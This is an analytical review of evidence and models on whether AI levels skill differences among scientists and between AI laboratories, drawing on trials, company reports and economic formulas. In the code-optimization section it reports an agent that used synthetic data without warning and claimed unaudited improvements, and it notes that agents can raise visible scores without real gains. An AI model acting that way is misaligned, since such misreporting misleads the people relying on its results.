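On May 16, 2025, MIT disavowed the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not requested this. MIT also said he was no longer at the university. Student privacy law and MIT policy prevented it from publishing the outcome of its review. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings.

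This paper should have no weight, even as weak evidence, because its data may not describe real scientists. A small or badly designed study, unlike this one, still contains some information, and a reader can allow for its flaws. The paper's disavowal isn't evidence of leveling either. MIT objected to the data, which leaves open whether top materials scientists gain most from such tools. Reviews and forecasts that relied on the paper lose that part of their support. Without it, the case that AI widens skill differences among scientists rests mainly on Zheng and colleagues' descriptive finding about senior authors.

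### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a randomized trial, on whether AI can give beginners practical skills that normally take training. To test whether AI lowers the barrier to dangerous work, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

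Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial's estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

AI looked more useful when Hong and colleagues examined partial progress. Participants with AI did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Growing cells was the task with the most successes. On that task, 68.8 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues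 chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Even an uplift of 1.4 would have left most of these novices far from expert performance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People with AI found it less helpful in the last week than in the second, while people without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. AI models sometimes gave wrong answers that beginners had little way to spot.

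The trial included no experts, so it can't show whether AI would have helped them more or less. Among the novices, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task, and this link was about as strong with AI as without it (for the same difference in score, the odds ratio was 1.84 with AI and 1.95 without). Prior experience in biology or with AI also made no clear difference to how much people gained. The trial therefore found no sign that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker novices, though it was small enough that it could easily have missed such an effect.

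The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may help novices more. Much of the difficulty also lay in handling physical materials, which AI research rarely involves. However, training large models also requires tacit knowledge.

### Tasks that open and tasks that close

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between tasks that AI opens and tasks that it closes, which could explain why AI might help weaker scientists with some parts of research and stronger ones with others. AI opens a task when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that people with general ability can do work that once required a specialist. It closes a task when only people with rare expertise can use it well, and the others drop out. They give data analysis in the social sciences as an example of opening and theoretical physics, where AI tools might benefit only those who can frame a good hypothesis,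 as an example of closing. AI would open a task if it raised everyone to a minimum level of performance, and would tend to close one that needs expert judgement.

AI can open a task to more people without leveling skill differences. Suppose that 1,000 specialists can do a certain analysis and AI lets another 9,000 people do it, but also speeds up the specialists so much that each still does ten times as much as a newcomer. A laboratory with no specialists would benefit because it could now do the analysis, but it might remain far behind a laboratory that has them.

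In Agrawal and colleagues' model, scientists move to the tasks where their skills are worth most, and research slows when some necessary task has too few people. They measure this with a geometric mean, which is sensitive to the thinnest part of the workforce. In an invented example with four equally important tasks, an even split of 25 percent of scientists on each gives a geometric mean of 25 percent. If AI draws 40 percent into each of two tasks and leaves 10 percent on each of the others, it falls to

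(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.2

Some laboratories seem to have avoided this problem by hiring. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cavalli's study of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. After AlphaFold was introduced, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

The skill of using AI can also be scarce. In a second model, Agrawal and colleagues divide scientists into those trained to use AI and those who aren't. As AI becomes usable for more tasks, the trained scientists' wages rise relative to the others', and the gap is smaller when more scientists have the training. The stronger workers in this model are those who know how to use AI, and they may not be the best in their field. Both models are theoretical. The researchers conjecture that physics fits the closing case and biology the opening case, and they illustrate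 this with examples.

In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) point out that AI can make more people able to do a task while reducing the number a team needs for it, if one scientist can use AI to write the code, analyse the data and draft the text. They examined author contribution statements from 117,211 PLOS ONE papers from 2018 to 2025. After 2022, the number of people sharing each task fell below its earlier trend, especially for developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Scientists also took on a narrower range of tasks. The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams, which had no established division of labour to change.

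These results depend on the comparison with 2022 and with the earlier trend. The simple averages hardly changed, with scientists doing 3.22 of six broad kinds of task per paper in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25. Every group of scientists had access to AI, so Bianchini and Coroama can't fully separate its effect from other changes.

Their averages do contain a small hint that technical work opened up to more team members. The share of a team's members who worked on data and code rose from 39.9 to 42.6 percent between those two periods, while the share who worked on ideas and methods fell from 66.5 to 65.1 percent. Teams also became slightly smaller. Members of small teams tend to share more of the work, which could explain the rise in the share working on data and code but not the fall in the share working on ideas and methods.

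## Which parts of frontier machine-learning research can AI level?

Machine-learning research takes place almost entirely on computers, where a coding agent can do the work directly, and many of its experiments produce a score. Chan, Winter and colleagues give both as reasons why AI may automate this research before most other work. But researchers also have to choose among plausible ideas that they can't check in advance. The entrepreneurs in Kenya faced the same kind of choice, and AI advice made the weaker ones do worse.

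AI levels the stages of research where anyone with basic training can get the same result from an agent, because weaker researchers gain most there. Where the result depends on who instructs the agent and checks its output, differences between researchers remain and may grow.

Most of the data come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the tools they describe. Their figures cover either all staff or the heaviest users, and don't separate stronger researchers from weaker ones.

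### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026 and more than 90 percent by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

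The eightfold figure is still somewhat informative. Suppose each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and testing. If that work took half of an engineer's time before AI, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of the time. So either the other work was never such a strict limit, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. Thomas Kwa uses similar reasoning to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become, though others at METR disagree with him. In the discussion of his estimate, one person describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

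In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff were reporting gains of up to twelvefold in informal polls on Slack, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way the company had framed them.

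Even if the median fourfold gain is accurate, weak engineers could have gained sixfold and strong ones twofold, or the reverse.

Anthropic describes a career ladder in which new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced employees receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic reports that Claude can now work out the method for an underspecified engineering problem, so people supply only the goal. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. If these figures are roughly right, agents have taken over the part of engineering in which experienced staff used to outperform beginners.

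AI review may also help weaker engineers catch up. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs. An automated reviewer gives a beginner's code some of the scrutiny it would otherwise get only from an expert colleague.

### Running experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

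In the six months before the September report, researchers still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A further OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), gives figures for tasks that agents completed alone. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share completed alone rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

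The agents' success rate varies widely by type of work. The next table combines figures from TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) and a Russian article on the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column applies the earlier formula for a worker who checks an AI's answers. It uses the same invented rates, with a weaker researcher fixing 20 percent of the agent's failures and a stronger one fixing 80 percent.

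| Task | Agent succeeds alone | Gap between weaker and stronger researcher, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 13 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 17 |
| Communication | 69% | 19 |
| Analysis | 58% | 25 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 34 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 39 |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% | 43 |
| Code for running models at scale | 25% | 45 |

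If the rescue rates are similar to these, agents have nearly eliminated skill differences between researchers in monitoring training runs, but most of the differences remain in building the systems those runs depend on. OpenAI's data don't include rescue rates, which a study of leveling would need to measure.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its compute. If a team of 60 people with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the speedups people report when asked directly, and close to the gains in value that technical workers reported in METR's survey. The question is hypothetical, but it forces people to weigh agents against something else they need.

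Some researchers use agents far more than others. TechRadar reports that in October the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The 90th-percentile researcher's usage was roughly 12 times the median in mid-August, by the figures in the September report, 7 times in September and about 10 times in October, so these figures don't show a steadily widening gap. They also don't establish that the heavy users are the better researchers. If they are, agents add the most labour to the people who already produce the most.

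### Optimizing code

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Because Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure in advance, a beginner who started the same test would presumably get much the same result as an expert.

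Agents can also let one person work across many fields. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) used an AI search tool to find recent papers with public code, then told Claude Code to reproduce each paper's result and improve on it. The agent reported an improvement on all eleven papers, in fields from image segmentation to bioinformatics, each within a working day. One program ran 193 times faster than the original.

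Suwannik did not audit the code, run it outside the agent's session, or check whether others had already published the same improvements. In the network-security case, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent built a simplified one and tested it on 50 networks instead of the paper's 200. In other cases, the agent misidentified data files or used synthetic data without warning that anything needed checking. Suwannik concludes that the human's main job was to doubt the results.

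Agents make it much easier to produce a plausible improvement, but people still have to find out whether it is real, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the field. A specialist in network security would probably see at once why a home-made simulator weakens a claim of improvement, while a newcomer might submit the result.

### Debugging large runs

When a large training run fails, the cause may be the code, the data, the hardware or the communication between thousands of machines. Experienced staff have seen many such failures, and little of what they learned from them appears in textbooks.

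Agents now supply some of that experience. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. The engineer's skill seems to have mattered little, but this is a single success chosen by the company, so it is only an illustration.

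OpenAI's evidence is broader. Several of its teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has ended its sessions. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. New employees may no longer need to know which colleague understands each system, which should help them more than it helps veterans.

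OpenAI uses these agents internally, on its own infrastructure. How much they help depends partly on what the employer has already built and recorded, as it did with the customer-support assistant, which learned from the company's past chats. A trailing developer that pays for access to the same model doesn't get the leader's code, error logs or notes.

Hard failures still require experienced researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In a laboratory without such researchers, one of these problems may stop a run that costs millions, even if its agents have fixed many routine failures.

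### Choosing the next step

Researchers make many small decisions, such as whether to rerun an experiment, look at the data or abandon an idea. To compare Claude's choices with those of its own researchers, Anthropic searched real work sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice.

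Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points. If the two results are independent, the 13-point rise is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. That selection could have a large effect. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 equally important decisions, 100 of which are detours, and a model beats the researcher on 64 of the detours and loses on 36. The model is then 28 ahead, but if its losses exceeded its wins by just 29 on the other 900 decisions, which the test doesn't cover, the researcher would be the better judge overall.

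If weaker researchers take more detours, an assistant that notices detours would help those researchers more and so tend to narrow the skill gap. Anthropic could check this with data it already has by repeating the comparison separately for junior and senior staff.

A cleaner test is to have AI predict a result before anyone knows it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A model that ranks ideas better than its user can raise the user's taste to a minimum level, much as ChatGPT did for weak writers' prose. But users benefit only if they follow the ranking when it is right, and someone who can't judge ideas may also have trouble judging advice about them.

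### Setting direction

In an April 2026 experiment on autonomous research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out its full ability? Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent.

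The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, ten times as long as two people working 40 hours each, and used about $18,000 of computing power. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. A good scoring rule turns an open question into something close to an optimization task.

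Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Workshops generally accept work at an earlier stage than the main conferences do.

According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. For the November report, the company asked researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models had come from. According to Infobae, they credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, the answers differed by team. Researchers on pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea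 was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training (the later phase that shapes a model's behaviour) and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Some of the staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One doubted that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. These recollections could be biased in either direction, because the company wants its agents to look capable and the employees take some pride in their own ideas.

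If people still supply nearly all the main ideas, the value of an agent's work at this stage depends heavily on who directs it. Even when Codex contributed an idea, it was working with a pre-training specialist who recognised that the idea was good.

### Low-hanging improvements

Agents improve some things quickly and then stop making progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach any apple but picks slowly. An agent is cheaper and picks faster, but only up to a certain height:

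apples left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is for the low apples that remain, which both can pick, and the second is for the high ones, which only people can pick. More spending on agents reduces only the first term. If half of the apples are within reach, an agent can at most halve the number left, however long it runs.

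Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. A laboratory should therefore use agents until their returns fall to the level of people's, then go back to people until a better agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that an agent in March 2026 could improve an already well-tuned algorithm as much as a professional could in about a week, though elsewhere in the same note they say about a month.

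Some evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records since May 2024. People devised one of the large improvements, Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that cut training time by 21 percent. Patches credited to AI saved about 1 percent each by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and merging two operations on the chip. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to settings, which together gave an 11 percent improvement. These results date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later agents can probably do better.

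The model can also describe two teams at different stages, though Cunningham and Shetty don't apply it to competitors. Suppose an agent can reach half of all the apples. A leading team has already picked 80 percent of the apples at every height, and a trailing team has picked 40 percent. Both then run the same agent until it finds nothing more.

| Team | Picked before agents | Picked after agents | Left before | Left after |
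|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 80% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Trailing | 40% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

The trailing team gains three times as many apples as the leading team, and the ratio between their harvests falls from 2 to about 1.3. The agent has leveled the teams by that measure, but a trailing team that was three years of human work behind is still three years behind. The agent halved what was left for both teams, and in this model people need the same amount of work to halve what is left whether the tree is full or nearly bare. It therefore saved both teams the same number of person-years. As with AI that adds a fixed amount to everyone's output, the ratio falls and the difference, here in years of work, stays the same.

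The conclusion changes if the leader has already made most of the easy improvements, either because it chose them first or because it has used agents for some time. Suppose that, out of 100 possible improvements, the leader has 5 easy and 30 hard ones left, while the trailing team has 30 easy and 40 hard ones left. The trailing team starts with twice as many left as the leader (70 against 35), but once both teams have used agents to make the easy improvements, it has only a third more (40 against 30). Agents can thus help a team with many easy improvements left make up a good deal of ground, but only once with each generation of agents, and the team then has more hard work left than the leader.

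A trailing team may not have to find the hard improvements itself. The Muon optimizer came out of a public project, and it is now in a standard software library and has been used to train several large models. The hard improvements that keep a team behind are the unpublished ones.

Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents can achieve less in pre-training, where full-scale tests are slow and expensive, than in areas such as prompt writing, where they can try many versions cheaply. OpenAI's interviews may complicate this, since the researchers who credited Codex with ideas were those working on pre-training. The two are compatible, because Cunningham and Shetty's model covers only agents working alone, not the help they give people. The model also assumes that compute for experiments is plentiful, which it often isn't.

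### Engineering, taste and unpublished know-how

Suppose a researcher's findings depend on how many ideas they can test and how many of those ideas are good:

findings = ideas tested × share that work

In a hypothetical example, a strong researcher tests 10 ideas a month and 30 percent work, for 3 findings, while a weak one tests 5 and 10 percent work, for an average of 0.5. The strong researcher produces six times as many findings because better engineering doubles the number of ideas tested and better taste triples the share that work.

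Now agents write and run the experiments, and both researchers test 20 ideas a month, as many as their computing budget allows. The strong researcher makes 6 findings and the weak one makes 2. The ratio has fallen from six to three, which is leveling, but the difference has grown from 2.5 findings to 4. If agents also propose ideas that work 20 percent of the time, the weak researcher can make 4 findings by using them, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the agents' ideas were as good as the strong researcher's, the difference would disappear.

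How much AI agents narrow differences in research performance depends on how much of the original difference came from engineering and on how good the agents' own ideas are.

There is a good case that engineering was a large part of frontier research. Research teams have long had more ideas than people to test them, and AI agents provide that labour at a price any funded team can pay. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Anthropic argues that taste matters less than people think, because ideas on the scale of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a weaker team with good agents can do most of what a stronger one does.

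Anthropic's argument is about the field as a whole, and it may not hold for the differences between researchers. Even if most progress comes from fixing what breaks, teams can still differ mainly in the rest of the work, especially once agents make everyone equally good at fixing. Anthropic says people keep an advantage for now in taste and judgement, meaning knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Each experiment an agent runs also uses compute, and a weak researcher can now waste it on twenty experiments a month instead of five.

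Unpublished know-how is a further obstacle, because leading companies guard it and an agent can't pass on what it hasn't seen. METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

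Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

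The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its gains also depend on methods that its competitors don't have. If access to a good model were enough to speed up research this much, the company would have little to hide, since it sells access to its models. But Anthropic has reasons to keep secrets whether or not they are valuable. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

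Agents may spread this know-how within a leading laboratory, because they can read the code and records that contain it. A new employee with an agent could then perform more like a veteran, while an equally able researcher at a trailing laboratory could not. Agents would therefore narrow differences within the leading laboratory but not between laboratories.

AI assistants may also reduce how much colleagues learn from each other. An Anthropic employee says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, which built up "a little mutual awareness", but now ask Claude instead. The decline of office hours at OpenAI saves experts' time, but experts shared some of what they know only when someone brought them a broken experiment. Neither company has measured whether its staff now learn less from one another.

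### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare weaker and stronger machine-learning researchers with and without AI. METR's trials randomized AI use, but only among experienced software developers. Anthropic compared its agents with two people, but did not compare stronger and weaker researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of records of staff working with agents, but the companies choose who uses the tools and for what, and neither has published results broken down by skill.

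An experiment could fill the gap by first measuring engineering skill and taste separately. Participants would build a small training program in a timed test, then predict which idea in each of several pairs had worked in unpublished experiments. Each person would then spend a week on each of two comparable research problems, one with an agent and one without. The experimenters would randomly assign which problem came with the agent and which came first. Everyone would get the same computing budget, so that researchers with agents could not do better simply by using more compute.

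A random half of the participants would choose their own ideas, and the rest would work from an expert's list. If agents close the gap between strong and weak researchers only in the group with the expert's list, the gap that remains in the other group is due to differences in taste. If agents close the gap in both groups, either it was mainly due to engineering skill, or the agents' ideas are good enough to make up for weak taste.

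The organisers would rerun each participant's best method at a larger scale on data that neither the participant nor the agent had seen. This matters because an agent can easily raise a visible score without finding a lasting improvement, and the agents' best method in Anthropic's safety experiment did not carry over well to larger models. Experts who don't know which work involved AI would also judge whether each finding was sound. The analysis should use the logarithm of output, since leveling is about ratios of output.

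Such an experiment has to be fairly large, because it estimates a difference between two effects. If participants' results on the two problems have a correlation of 0.5, and weaker researchers gain half a standard deviation more than stronger ones, about 125 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An experiment that gave each person only one problem would need about 500. If 125 people used agents at the rate the median OpenAI researcher did in October, they would use about $1.5 million worth in a five-day week, not counting salaries and the cost of experiments.

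Recruiting researchers for such an experiment would be harder than paying for it. METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, and machine-learning researchers probably would too. The organisers could instead give the comparison group an agent from a year earlier. The experiment would no longer measure the full effect of AI, but it would show whether newer agents bring weaker researchers closer to stronger ones.

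## If two developers use the same AI, does the gap between them narrow?

Two researchers in the same laboratory share chips, code, internal records and models, so they differ in little besides skill. An agent that helps the weaker one more shrinks the ratio of their productivity. Two laboratories can differ in all of these things, and an agent does not change the difference in chips.

Averaging across a laboratory's researchers also weakens the effect. In the earlier example of two laboratories with 100 researchers each, weak researchers gained 40 percent and strong ones 10 percent, but the trailing laboratory as a whole gained only 20 percent and the leader 13 percent.

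### A model of two developers

A simple formula combines these uplifts with computing power:

R = (uL)^a × E^(1−a)

R is a developer's research effort, L is the number of its human researchers, u is their uplift from AI, and E is experimental compute, the computing power it uses to test ideas. The weight of labour, a, is between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5, doubling either labour or compute raises research effort by 41 percent. At a = 0.25, doubling labour raises it by 19 percent and doubling compute raises it by 68 percent. Economists often use formulas of this form, but nobody has shown that AI research follows this one, and the numbers in the example are invented.

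Suppose a is 0.5. The leader has 10 units of researchers and 10 of compute, and the follower has 4 and 2.

| Leader's uplift | Follower's uplift | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 2 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 1.5 | 17.3 | 3.5 | 5 times |

Equal uplift multiplies both developers' effort by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Both could become ten times as productive per researcher, and the leader would still have 3.5 times the follower's effort. The relative gap narrows only if the follower's uplift is larger. Even when the follower has twice the leader's uplift, the absolute difference in effort grows slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3.

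Skill leveling among staff is unlikely to produce a twofold difference in uplift. In the example of 100 researchers, the uplift is 1.2 for the follower and 1.13 for the leader, which reduces the leader's advantage from 3.5 to 3.4. If all the follower's researchers were weak and all the leader's were strong, the uplifts would be 1.4 and 1.1, and the leader's advantage would still be 3.1.

To isolate compute, suppose the two developers have equally many researchers and the leader has five times the compute. The follower matches the leader's effort when

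follower's uplift / leader's uplift = (leader's compute / follower's compute)^((1−a)/a)

If labour's weight, a, is 0.5, the follower needs 5 times the leader's uplift. At 0.25 it needs 125 times (5³), and at 0.75 it needs 1.7 times. Whether leveling could matter therefore depends heavily on this weight, which nobody has measured.

A company's spending can help estimate that number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the weight of each input equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At a = 1/3, the follower would need 25 times the leader's uplift. But that estimate dates from 2024, before companies spent much on agents, and if a company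 misjudges what its chips are worth, its spending shares won't match the weights.

### Can labour replace compute?

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 between code and human effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity between labour and compute from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

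A regression on 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that compute and labour can readily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the largest models, which requires larger and more expensive tests because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

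The two answers have very different consequences for a follower. The next table again uses equal staff and a fivefold compute gap, with equal weight on the two inputs and a leader's uplift of 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift the follower needs to match the leader |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | None is enough: its effort can't exceed 4, against the leader's 10 |
| 0 | None is enough: its effort stays at 2 |

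Whitfill and Wu could not establish which estimate is right. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would be nine times the compute of the final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would bias the regression only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

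The first estimate is fragile too. It stays well above 1 in most of the checks, but it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They also assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so the data show how companies substituted between human researchers and chips, not how well agents can make up for missing chips.

Better extrapolation from small experiments would loosen the limit set by compute. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve such predictions, but that small experiments may reveal little about the largest models. They describe the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed.

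A follower could also do its research at a smaller scale. If its models and its research compute are both a fifth the size of the leader's, each developer can run the same number of experiments near the size of its own largest model. The follower's methods might then keep pace, but its models would still be smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that some innovations, including the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so they favour developers that can do larger runs.

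### Agents also run on chips

So far, this section has assumed that AI uplift requires no compute. In practice, agents need inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models, so a leader with more chips can run more agents. Whitfill and Wu assume that once AI can do everything a researcher does, a developer's labour equals its human researchers plus the AI workers its inference compute can support.

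Suppose the leader has 1,000 researchers and the follower has 400, and both run the same AI. The leader has enough inference compute for 10,000 AI workers, and the follower has a fifth as much, enough for 2,000. The AI workers increase the leader's advantage in labour from 2.5 times (1,000 against 400) to 4.6 times (11,000 against 2,400). If the leader also has five times the experimental compute, and labour and compute are weighted equally (a = 0.5), its advantage in research effort grows from 3.5 to 4.8 times. As AI workers increasingly outnumber people, this advantage approaches 5, the ratio of the two developers' compute, whatever the weight of labour.

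If AI running on chips did most of the research labour, it would undo leveling between laboratories even if every researcher in the world had the same model. A follower could no longer match the leader by having as many good people. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

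Better models can partly make up for having fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a factor for model quality. They combine two older studies, which cover different tasks and model generations, to estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to about 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's inference compute would then need a model 8 to 15 ECI points better to get the same amount of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues note that the range is out of date.

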